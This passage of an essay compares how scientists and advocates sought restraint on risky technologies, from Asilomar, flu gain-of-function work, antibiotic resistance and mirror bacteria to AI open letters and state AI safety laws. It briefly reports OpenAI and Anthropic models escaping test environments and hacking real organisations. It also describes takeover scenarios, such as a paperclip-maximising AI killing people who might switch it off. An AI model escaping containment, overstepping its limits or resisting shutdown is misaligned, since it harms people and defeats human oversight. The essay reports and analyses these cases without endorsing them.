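In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into the DNA of another, producing what they called recombinant DNA. At Stanford, Berg joined genes from a bacterium to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. Robert Pollack, a younger scientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, worried that this DNA might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Laboratory workers could then carry bacteria with tumour genes. Berg had not planned to put the DNA into bacteria, but he couldn't be certain that his staff were safe. According to the National Library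 of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he held off on further work.

Other laboratories went ahead, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put a working spliced gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy's president turned to Berg. In April 1974 Berg gathered seven colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and in July the group published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. Time's *Doomsday* describes these as experiments with animal tumour viruses and ones that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

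Many scientists protested, but everyone seems to have observed the halt. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. Despite some loud objections, the scientists agreed to resume the research under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued those rules in July 1976, two years after the letter. The aerosol ban, the quickest of the chemical cases, took twice as long.

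The rules matched the precautions to the experiment. Physical containment had four levels, from ordinary good practice to airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Biological containment meant using strains of *E. coli* that would survive poorly outside the laboratory, so that safety didn't depend on everyone always being careful. At the middle of its three levels, only about one bacterium in 100 million was likely to survive outside. In a hypothetical case where someone poured ten billion of these bacteria down a sink, about 100 would live.

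Szilard had asked physicists for similar restraint in 1939 and couldn't get all of them to agree. Berg's request was easier to accept because it was temporary and the people it affected would soon meet to decide what came next. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and NIH paid for most of the work, so it could withhold money from anyone who ignored its rules.

Scientists also feared what would happen if they did nothing. Berg recalled in a *Nature* article, described in Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*, that one speaker at Asilomar predicted public anger and legislation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, which covers six cases including Berg's and Szilard's, likewise finds that self-restraint is more likely in a small field, when the risk is salient and when the government looks ready to step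 in.

Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, attributes the success mainly to trust. He points out that the people who raised the alarm were doing the experiments themselves and had every reason to want to continue. They also settled the matter before a permanent opposition could form. Berg isn't a neutral judge of his own work, but Congress did leave the subject to NIH. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, adopted its own ordinance in 1977, so the National Library of Medicine is not quite right in reporting that no proposed law passed at any level of government.

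Berg shared the work with several others. Pollack noticed the danger, the scientists at the 1973 conference reported it to the academy, and Maxine Singer and Richard Roblin organised Asilomar with Berg. But a request to stop research carries more weight when it comes from a leader in the technique who has already stopped his own, as Berg had. Szilard lacked that standing. Berg came close to being a champion, though for his profession rather than the public. Once NIH had rules and a committee to revise them, the system could run without him.

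The danger also turned out to be small. Berg says that researchers have since done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health, and NIH could loosen its rules within a few years as the evidence came in. The case is good evidence that a respected scientist can get a field to accept caution without giving up much, but it is doubtful that the caution prevented any harm.

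Most criticism of Asilomar concerns what the organisers left out. They excluded biological weapons on the grounds that the 1972 convention already covered them. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) calls this a pretence and says the organisers feared an alarmist overreaction. The convention was a poor safeguard anyway, because the Soviet Union was by then planning to use genetic engineering in its secret weapons programme.

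The molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained in the year of the meeting that it had ignored wider social and ethical questions, including the eventual engineering of human beings. Inf'OGM (2025), a French site critical of genetic engineering, still quotes him. The historian Susan Wright goes further in an email that appears in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*. She argues that the meeting was designed to support a decision to have NIH develop voluntary controls, and that the organisers therefore had to exclude the most fundamental questions.

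Berg replies that those problems were still far off and that the meeting had only three days to deal with the immediate hazards. A narrow agenda probably helped the scientists to agree. But whoever convenes a field also strongly influences what it doesn't discuss, and nobody with Berg's standing was pressing for weapons to be put back on the agenda. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that governing themselves gave scientists autonomy in the short run but led to distrust later.

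Financial interests would make a similar halt harder to achieve today. Stanford applied for a patent on gene splicing in November 1974, during the original halt, and a 1980 law encouraged American universities to patent discoveries made with federal money. Researchers with patents to protect have more reason to keep quiet about their work than Berg's colleagues did.

### Flu experiments and rival experts

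In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but hardly ever passed from one person to another. The teams wanted to find out which mutations would let it spread between people, so that health officials could watch for them in birds. Critics replied that the teams had created the danger they were studying. This is the best-known example of gain-of-function research, although the term also covers a lot of harmless biology.

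In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to their work, which ended up lasting about a year. The halt resembled Berg's, but the researchers mostly wanted time to explain the benefits of their work before resuming it. A federal advisory board first recommended leaving key details out of the two papers, then dropped that recommendation after seeing revised versions, and journals published both that year.

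The dispute revived after a series of accidents. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention admitted that dozens of its staff might have come into contact with live anthrax, and in early July a worker found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom near Washington. That month a group of scientists met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and called for a halt to experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until somebody had properly assessed the risks and benefits. Hundreds of others signed the Cambridge Working Group's statement. The group's best-known member was the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch. Within weeks a rival group, Scientists for Science, was collecting signatures in defence of the research.

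The two sides' estimates of the risk were extraordinarily far apart. Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, started from records suggesting about two accidental infections for every 1,000 years of work in a high-containment laboratory. They multiplied this by the chance that one infected worker would start an outbreak nobody could contain, which they put at between 5% and 60%:

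*0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001*

*0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012*

On these figures, one laboratory working for one year has roughly a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier, reasoning from the precautions at his own laboratory, estimated that such an accident would happen there less than once in 33 billion years. Even Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure is about three million times higher. Fouchier's estimate is hard to take seriously because it leaves almost no room for a mistake in his reasoning. But eminent virologists disagreed with eminent epidemiologists, so officials couldn't simply do what the experts recommended.

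In October 2014 the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. The Cambridge Working Group had called for a pause, and the accidents probably explain the timing. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began reviewing each risky project before funding it, largely in private. Neither side had won outright, which is about what Sabatier would expect of two coalitions of similar strength.

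COVID-19 then made a dispute among specialists partisan, because many Americans, especially Republicans, suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a stricter policy, a deadline it missed. The order went further than anything the Cambridge Working Group had obtained, but a later president can easily revoke it.

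The experts were still divided by then. When scientists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the 50th anniversary, they agreed about mirror life but not about gain-of-function research, according to Biosafety Now, which campaigns for tighter controls. A champion might have helped, but only one whom both camps trusted, and by 2014 almost every prominent scientist had signed one camp's statement or the other's. Lipsitch was asking other people to stop their experiments. Berg had given up his own before asking his colleagues to join him, and none of the leading flu researchers did that.

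### Sally Davies and drug-resistant infections

Every course of antibiotics kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves more room for resistant ones. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance in 1945, so nobody needed a champion to notice the danger. But for decades no politician felt obliged to do something about it.

Davies became England's chief medical officer in 2011, after holding the post temporarily for several months. In a 2013 report she called antimicrobial resistance a catastrophic threat, and she has often spoken of a "post-antibiotic apocalypse", as Devex's *Q&A* notes. She had direct access to ministers, and from 2014 to 2016 she sat on the executive board of the World Health Organization. She fits the definition of a champion better than anyone else in these five cases.

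Davies had help from the economist Jim O'Neill, whom the prime minister, David Cameron, asked in 2014 to lead an independent review of antimicrobial resistance. The UK government later said it had wanted an economist's skills and his understanding of emerging economies. The review estimated that resistance was already killing 700,000 people a year and that, if nothing changed, it would kill 10 million a year by 2050 and cost the world economy about $100 trillion. Civil Service Quarterly's *Building an international coalition to combat antimicrobial resistance* (2017) repeats these figures. In Civil Service World's *There really is no such thing as too much creativity*, Davies credits the review with presenting resistance as a threat to prosperity, which gave finance ministers a reason to listen.

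The 10 million figure came from a pessimistic scenario. A large 2024 study in *The Lancet* forecast about 1.9 million deaths a year directly from resistance by 2050, though it counted only bacteria, and O'Neill also included HIV and malaria. Kuran and Sunstein worried about claims like the 10 million figure, which gain credibility as people repeat them. Resistance is a serious problem on either estimate, but the larger one probably helped more in getting policymakers' attention.

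Davies spent much of her time bringing governments together. In May 2016 she co-hosted officials from more than 20 countries and international organisations in London, as the Department of Health's *Antimicrobial resistance* (2016) reports. That September all 193 UN members agreed a political declaration, after a campaign that she co-led, according to her official biography, *Professor Dame Sally Davies*. O'Neill thinks his review also contributed materially to the declaration. Davies took the same approach before a second UN meeting in September 2024. Walport (2024) says in *The world together solving the antibiotic emergency* that the Royal Society held a preparatory event that May at her request.

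Her campaign won more attention than it did anything else.

| | Gains | Shortfalls |
|---|---|---|
| **Attention** | UN declarations in 2016 and 2024; a regular place in G20 discussions | Not on the official agenda of the 2018 World Health Assembly |
| **Money** | Britain's Fleming Fund, which paid for laboratories and surveillance in up to 25 countries | Britain decided in 2025 to end the fund as it cut foreign aid |
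| **New drugs** | Some new antibiotics, including new types for gonorrhoea | Few that work in new ways, and makers that went bankrupt |
| **Deaths** | A UN target of 10% fewer deaths associated with resistance by 2030 | About 1.14 million deaths directly from resistance in 2021, compared with 1.06 million in 1990 |

The death figures can't show whether the campaign worked. The world's population grew by about half between those two years, so the death rate fell by more than a quarter. But much of that fall came from fewer young children dying of infections, thanks to vaccines and cleaner water, and most of it happened before Davies began campaigning.

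The shortage of new drugs is more revealing because publicity does little to fix it. Health services want new antibiotics to exist, but they also want doctors to save them for infections that nothing else can treat. Suppose, for illustration, that a company spends $1 billion developing an antibiotic and doctors give it to 10,000 patients a year at $2,000 each. The company would take in $20 million a year and need 50 years to recover its costs, far longer than a patent lasts. Something like this happened to Achaogen, an American company that won approval for an antibiotic in 2018 and went bankrupt less than a year later.

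One solution is to pay companies a fixed annual fee for access to a drug, regardless of how much of it doctors use. England began doing this for two antibiotics in 2022, but its market is too small to change what companies choose to develop. A similar US bill, first introduced in 2020, had not passed five years later. O'Neill's Review on Antimicrobial Resistance listed a global public awareness campaign first among its ten areas for action. More awareness may reduce unnecessary prescriptions, but it would not have kept Achaogen in business.

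Much of the remaining inaction on drug resistance is what McConnell and ’t Hart call reluctant. Governments accept that the problem is real and have signed declarations about it, but the remedy is expensive and each would prefer others to pay. The safe motherhood campaigners felt they lacked a leader like Jim Grant. Drug resistance has had a similar leader for over a decade, along with a well-known statistic and the support of a G7 government, but work on it is still short of money. Grant had cheap vaccines to offer, which may have mattered more than his leadership.

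It is too early to know whether the attention would outlast Davies, who left her post in 2019 but has remained influential as Britain's special envoy on the subject. Some of her influence has passed into institutions. The 2024 meeting agreed to create an independent panel on the evidence, and an interviewer in the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's *Turning Global Commitments into One Health Action* calls the UK a prominent champion. But the end of the Fleming Fund suggests that a state's commitment can be less reliable than a person's.

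### The warning about mirror life

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from "left-handed" amino acids and their DNA from "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Chemists can make mirror-image proteins and stretches of mirror-image DNA, but nobody has made a mirror cell.

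In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should try to make a mirror bacterium, which they thought was at least a decade away. Immune systems recognise and break down microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not work against mirror-image molecules. A mirror bacterium could therefore infect people, animals and plants without setting off many of their normal defences. The viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check probably couldn't attack it either. It would struggle to digest most food, but the group thought it could live on some simple nutrients that have no handedness.

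No one person led this effort. The group that wrote the article included two Nobel laureates, immunologists, plant scientists and specialists in building synthetic cells, and it also published a technical report of about 300 pages. One member, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but stopped. Stopping her own work repeated the most persuasive part of Berg's example, though she was one of a group. Inglesby also signed, which suggests that experts who had taken one side in the gain-of-function dispute could still join a broad agreement on another danger.

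The group did much of what people want a champion to do. It noticed a danger, explained it to outsiders and made one clear demand, that nobody create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. Its members then took the demand to others. Adamala was among about 300 people at the 2025 anniversary meeting at Asilomar, which Michigan Public (2025) covered. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025), no single issue dominated that meeting, so the attendees agreed on mirror life without all having come to discuss it.

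The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund now supports this work, and scientists held further conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. This is quick progress on a danger that has harmed nobody, but neither the scientists nor the committee can bind a government.

The group also had advantages that other campaigns can't copy. Nobody was selling a mirror bacterium or close to making one, and only a handful of laboratories had the skills to try. Researchers who want mirror-image molecules as medicines can make them chemically, without a living cell. Almost nobody's career depended on making mirror bacteria, whereas the flu researchers would have had to give up work they had built up over years. With these advantages, the group might have succeeded even if its experts had been divided.

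Meselson would have objected to the publicity, because a 300-page report on why an organism would be hard to stop could interest somebody who wanted a weapon. The scientists who published it evidently decided that the greater danger was a well-meaning laboratory building the organism step by step without realising the risk. Publishing seems reasonable while the technology is a decade away, but the risk of doing so grows as the work becomes easier.

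Agreement is already weaker on the steps that lead to a mirror cell. The most important is building a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the molecular machine that assembles proteins. It could produce long-lasting drugs that the body doesn't break down, but it would remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror bacterium. Some scientists want to stop before anybody makes one, while others think this would mean giving up useful medicine to avoid a remote danger. It is easy to sign a statement against mirror bacteria while nobody can make them, but restraint will be harder once a laboratory has a working mirror ribosome, a company that wants to use it and rivals in other countries who never signed.

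## Artificial intelligence: many advocates and no single leader

Action on AI risk has many well-known advocates, but they disagree about what governments should do and even about what the danger is. The scientists who warned about mirror life agreed on a demand before there were any mirror bacteria to sell, while AI researchers missed the chance to agree that early. When many of the most famous AI researchers spoke up in 2023, ChatGPT already had around 100 million users, and several of those giving the warnings ran companies that were competing to build the technology.

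### How slow is AI risk?

People foresaw a danger from intelligent machines long before anyone could build them. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) traces the worry from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 to the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. In that sense AI risk is slow. Whether its harm also builds up gradually depends on the type of catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes two kinds of AI catastrophe. In a "decisive" catastrophe, very advanced AI causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or cripples civilisation for good. The standard illustration is Nick Bostrom's machine whose goal is to make paperclips, which kills people because they might switch it off and because it can use the material in their bodies. In an "accumulative" catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes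 a collapse from which it can't recover.

Kasirzadeh's example of an accumulative catastrophe is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and hackers use networks of household devices to attack power grids. Governments watch everybody, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A healthy society could probably cope with any one of these problems, but they make one another worse. She compares the process to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor.

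Kulveit and colleagues (2025) think, in *Gradual Disempowerment*, that people could lose control as AI takes over more of the work and human influence over the economy, culture and the state erodes. This would not require a collapse, a hostile machine or a sudden leap in what AI can do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such accounts still assume uninterrupted AI progress, which is far from certain.

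Many of the people most worried about AI reject the word "slow" because they expect companies to automate AI research soon, after which each system could help design the next faster than people can follow. Some activists are encouraged by the British campaign against slavery, but Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that the campaign took two decades to end the slave trade and three more to abolish slavery. Hardin (2026) writes in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* that leading experts believe AI able to outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks is less than ten years away. If they are right, even a campaign as fast as the one against CFCs, which took 13 years from the first warning to the Montreal Protocol, would finish too late.

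AI risk may develop slowly at first and then quickly, more like a pandemic than leaded petrol. But some of its harms are already here, and a champion would have to persuade people angry about lost work or wrongful arrests that they share a cause with people who fear a sudden takeover. The leading advocates have seldom tried to do so so far.

### What the leading advocates want

Geoffrey Hinton is probably the best-known advocate. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and won a Nobel Prize in physics the following year. He has said that companies should devote about a third of their computing power to safety, and he has supported both state laws and a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. But he doesn't run a campaign or have a bill of his own. Waging Nonviolence observes that one might have expected his warning about the end of humanity to start a movement, "but that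 news cycle moved on".

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) with Hinton, comes closest to combining public standing with an institutional role. He chairs the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a summit in Britain in November 2023. The report reviews evidence but does not recommend policy, so his most official role is as an expert adviser, much as Haas would expect. Bengio also founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI without goals of its own.

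Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants developers to show that a system is safe before they release it, as drug companies must. He and Bengio testified before a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, alongside Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Access to decision-makers has not been the main obstacle for any of them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Yudkowsky declined to sign a call for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little. He argued in TIME for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and said governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce it. The two published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025 and met Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices the following February. Transformer describes this outreach as a change of course after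 decades of treating public persuasion as a distraction.

Yudkowsky's article did win at least one useful convert. John Sherman, the campaigner who called AI safety "islands", was a television producer in Baltimore who knew nothing about AI until he read it. He now runs a group that explains the danger to ordinary people. One advocate had a real effect here, but we can infer little from a single convert about how many readers the article put off.

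The Future of Life Institute, whose president is the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, collects other people's signatures. Tegmark is a forceful speaker, but he doesn't always describe public opinion carefully. When the institute released a poll in 2025, he said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll found that 5% supported the current state of unregulated development, but the other 95% must include people who wanted something milder than a halt or had no view. The more relevant figure was the 64% who thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

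Company heads, unlike outside advocates, can slow down their own work, but they also have the most obvious reason not to. TIME reported in 2023 that Sam Altman of OpenAI had called for global regulation while resisting the European Union's version. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman has since given money to Leading the Future, a network of political fundraising groups (super PACs) that opposes strict AI laws. According to Transformer, Bostrom's bestseller warning about AI, *Superintelligence* (2014), was part of the reason for founding OpenAI. Szilard's letter about the bomb similarly encouraged his own government to build one.

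These demands conflict in ways that even a good chairman couldn't resolve. Russell would allow superintelligence if its makers could prove it safe, whereas Yudkowsky thinks nobody is close to being able to prove that. Amodei warns about the technology but also builds it, because he thinks cautious companies should be at the front. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called that position "intellectually dishonest". LeCun thinks today's language models are a dead end and has dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence, so in his view there is no cause to lead.

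Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher known for her work on biased AI systems, objects for a different reason. The 2023 letter calling for a pause cited research by her and her co-authors as evidence of the risks. They replied that the call distracted from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and flooding the internet with synthetic text. They wanted companies to disclose their training data. Hinton later said his concerns were different from Gebru's, which he did not consider "existentially serious".

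Kasirzadeh argues that the accumulative view can reconcile the two camps, because the harms Gebru describes could add up to the disaster Hinton fears. This is reasonable as theory, but turning it into a shared campaign would be harder. Gebru's side has spent years arguing that talk of extinction serves AI companies, and a joint leader would have to persuade them to accept some of that talk.

### Four joint statements

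With no single leader, advocates have mostly spoken together through open letters. The first big one, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't. Its 31,810 signatories included Elon Musk, who launched a rival AI company the same year, as well as Bengio and Russell.

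No laboratory paused, but six months later the Future of Life Institute claimed in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that the letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". The letter did cause an argument, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 only eight days before the letter's date, and people would have talked about AI anyway. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of why experts signed, found that the public became aware of only a few signatories, such as Musk and Tegmark. The hundreds of researchers who gave the letter its credibility remained unknown to the public, and it is unclear how many of them agreed with all of it.

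Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published a much shorter statement. Its single 22-word sentence put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Meta's leaders did not. The organisers said they wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took the danger seriously. In Granovetter's terms, they were making scattered supporters visible to one another without a champion, although the need to do this is one of the better reasons for wanting one.

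The sentence proposed no policy, which is probably why so many rivals could sign it. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), Meredith Whittaker pointed out that some leading signatories had the power to enact a pause themselves, and Joanna Bryson called the statement "openly regulatory interference".

This statement has the most easily traced result of the four. In September 2023 von der Leyen (2023), the president of the European Commission, read the whole sentence aloud in her annual address to the European Parliament and proposed a global panel on AI like the one that advises governments on climate change. The United Nations agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, though others had also suggested one. Von der Leyen also urged Parliament to finish the EU's AI Act, but the Commission had proposed that law two years before the statement appeared.

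In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked for much more in a new statement, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. More than 700 people had signed when AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) appeared, and the total later passed 134,000. The signatories ranged from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and included Beatrice Fihn, who had led the campaign for the nuclear ban treaty.

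No government has adopted the prohibition, and the signatories disagree about what they signed. Russell described it as only a demand for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. An acknowledged leader could have settled the meaning, though perhaps with fewer signatories.

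The letter of 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, came from inside the companies. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

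Their reason for going to the government is that AI labs face a prisoner's dilemma, the term used in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Suppose two companies each choose whether to race or slow down, with invented scores from 0 to 4 for the results. If both slow down, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 1. A company that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Whatever the other does, each company scores higher by racing, so both race and get 1. An advocate who persuades only one of them to slow down lowers that company's score to 0 and raises the less cautious company's score to 4.

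Now suppose both companies come to believe that winning the race could be disastrous even for the winner, so the score for racing alone drops from 4 to 2. Each company then does better by slowing down, as long as it can be sure the other will too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that countries can cooperate more easily as their governments come to see uncontrolled AI as more harmful. Advocates can help change those beliefs, but they can't assure one side that the other will slow down, because that requires someone who can inspect a rival's data centre.

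By the end of August, the letter's clearest traceable result was modest. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, endorsed it on 4 August and called for mandatory rules. But *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026) began with the news that OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped their test environments and hacked real organisations. That event may have influenced him as much as the letter's 1,300 signatures.

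### The laws and the people who passed them

Binding rules have come from legislators, and mostly from people with no national reputation.

| Law | Sponsors | Outside backers | Opponents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | European Commission; Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache in Parliament | Consumer and digital rights groups; Future of Life Institute on general-purpose AI | Technology companies; France, Germany and Italy on binding rules for the most capable models | In force from August 2024, with some duties later postponed |
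| **California SB 1047** | Scott Wiener | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, the youth group Encode, Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Musk | OpenAI, Google, Meta, venture capital firms, some Democrats in Congress | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| **California SB 53** | Scott Wiener | Encode, Anthropic | Industry trade groups | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes | Hinton, Bengio, Encode | Leading the Future, until amendments; trade groups | Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in December 2025 |
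| **Illinois SB 315** | Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen | Anthropic, OpenAI | Five state senators voted no | Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026 |

The two California bills are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, since they had the same author, the same governor and much the same subject. The famous scientists supported SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have allowed the state to sue a developer whose model caused a catastrophe, and required companies to be able to shut their models down. Newsom objected that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. He then sought advice from a group of academics that included Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher who had opposed the bill. Wiener drew on their report for SB 53, which mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. SB 53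 became law exactly a year after the veto.

Famous endorsers evidently weren't enough to get SB 1047 enacted in 2024. But comparing it with SB 53 can't show that their endorsements were useless, because SB 53 required less, and the fight over SB 1047 may have made a milder bill look reasonable.

Wiener behaved as Kingdon would expect of a policy entrepreneur. He had a bill ready, lost, let its opponents help redesign it, and tried again. He is well known in San Francisco, but most American voters have probably never heard of him.

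Bores became famous in a more unusual way, after Leading the Future campaigned against him. His RAISE Act requires large AI companies to report on their safeguards against catastrophes, including ones that could injure more than 50 people, according to Newsday. Leading the Future opposed the original bill and accepted the amended one, but made Bores its main target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan. It spent roughly $8 million against him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. He had been polling in single digits before the attacks began, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

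*Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that Bores had about 35% to Lasher's 39% with 85% of the vote counted. Candidates often rise from single digits as voters learn their names, so Leading the Future wasn't responsible for all of his prominence, but it did generate much of his publicity. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that Bores's backers wanted to be able to say they had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion". Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so the district was going to have a supporter of AI regulation whichever of them won.

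The Illinois bill suggests that these laws no longer depend on the people who wrote the first ones. An advocate travelled from state to state for Erin's Law, whereas the Illinois drafters borrowed heavily from the text of the California and New York laws. They also added the country's first mandatory annual audits of AI companies by outsiders. The bill passed by 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national framework.

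Wiener, Bores and their colleagues therefore did much of what people want from a champion. They turned a vague worry into specific duties, found votes, and persisted after defeats. Scientists had noticed the danger and explained it, and groups such as Encode had organised support. This division of labour worked for disclosure and audits, but it has not produced a law that would stop a company from building superintelligence. The sponsors seem to recognise the limits of what they passed. In September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) asked the companies to agree on a slower pace themselves because government might not move fast enough.

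### The argument over a mass movement

For years AI safety advocates preferred to work out of public view, in laboratories, think tanks and government offices. They helped shape an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023, the EU's testing and transparency rules, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which evaluates new models. But President Trump rescinded the order and the EU delayed parts of its law. Officials can remove rules that a few other officials wrote, and no voters had organised to defend these.

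Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, who wants a public movement, told Transformer that the cause will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies itself with groups that have power of their own, such as workers and parents. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks technical people underestimate how much the public can understand. In her view, the climate movement's mixture of street protests, local campaigns and activist shareholders works because everyone involved wants less warming. But she isn't sure that Hollywood writers, opponents of local data centres and researchers worried about superintelligence could agree on a common goal.

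In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that advocates shouldn't try to build a movement. He argues that movements hold together by committing to specific demands, and that their members treat any change as betrayal. Useful AI policy keeps changing. A movement formed in 2023 might still be demanding a pause at the level of GPT-4, which many systems have since passed, or a limit of 10²⁵ calculations per training run. Companies now also improve models by letting them compute for longer when answering, so a limit on training would miss part of the danger.

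Leicht expects an AI movement to drift until people with more popular grievances about jobs, the environment or large corporations take it over. It would drift because nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling, whereas a campaign for safer roads can move from seat belts to speed limits because the public can see whether fewer people are dying.

Leicht also thinks organising could ruin support that already exists. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. He attributes this to senators' belief that the opposition was genuine, with Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn as its public faces. If AI safety funders had built that opposition beforehand, supporters of the ban could have dismissed it as fake. His account leaves out the state governors and attorneys general who also objected and had a clear interest in keeping their powers. Still,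 diffuse concern evidently helped block the ban, though blocking a measure is usually easier than passing a law.

The evidence on Leicht's main point is mixed. The 2023 pause letter did go out of date quickly, but the Future of Life Institute replaced its demand within three years and collected more than four times as many signatures for the new one. Signing an online letter takes little effort, so signatories may never have felt committed to the old demand. The 2025 wording also avoids the problem Leicht describes, because it refers to scientific consensus and public support, which don't become obsolete when the hardware changes. It does so by being vague enough for signatories to disagree about whether it is a ban.

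Leicht's argument may also be a reason to want a champion, though he doesn't say so. Supporters who have memorised a number will resist changing it, but those who trust a leader may accept the leader's word that it is obsolete. Wiener could rewrite his bill within months of the veto because he didn't have to consult a membership, though the same freedom would let a leader make a bad deal.

Leicht recommends a set of narrow organisations, each speaking for a real constituency. His model is Encode, which has combined its identity as a youth group with support for laws on child sexual abuse material. This approach looks a lot like what happened in California and New York. It is less clear that such groups could win a restriction that the largest companies were determined to stop.

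### The cost of a famous face

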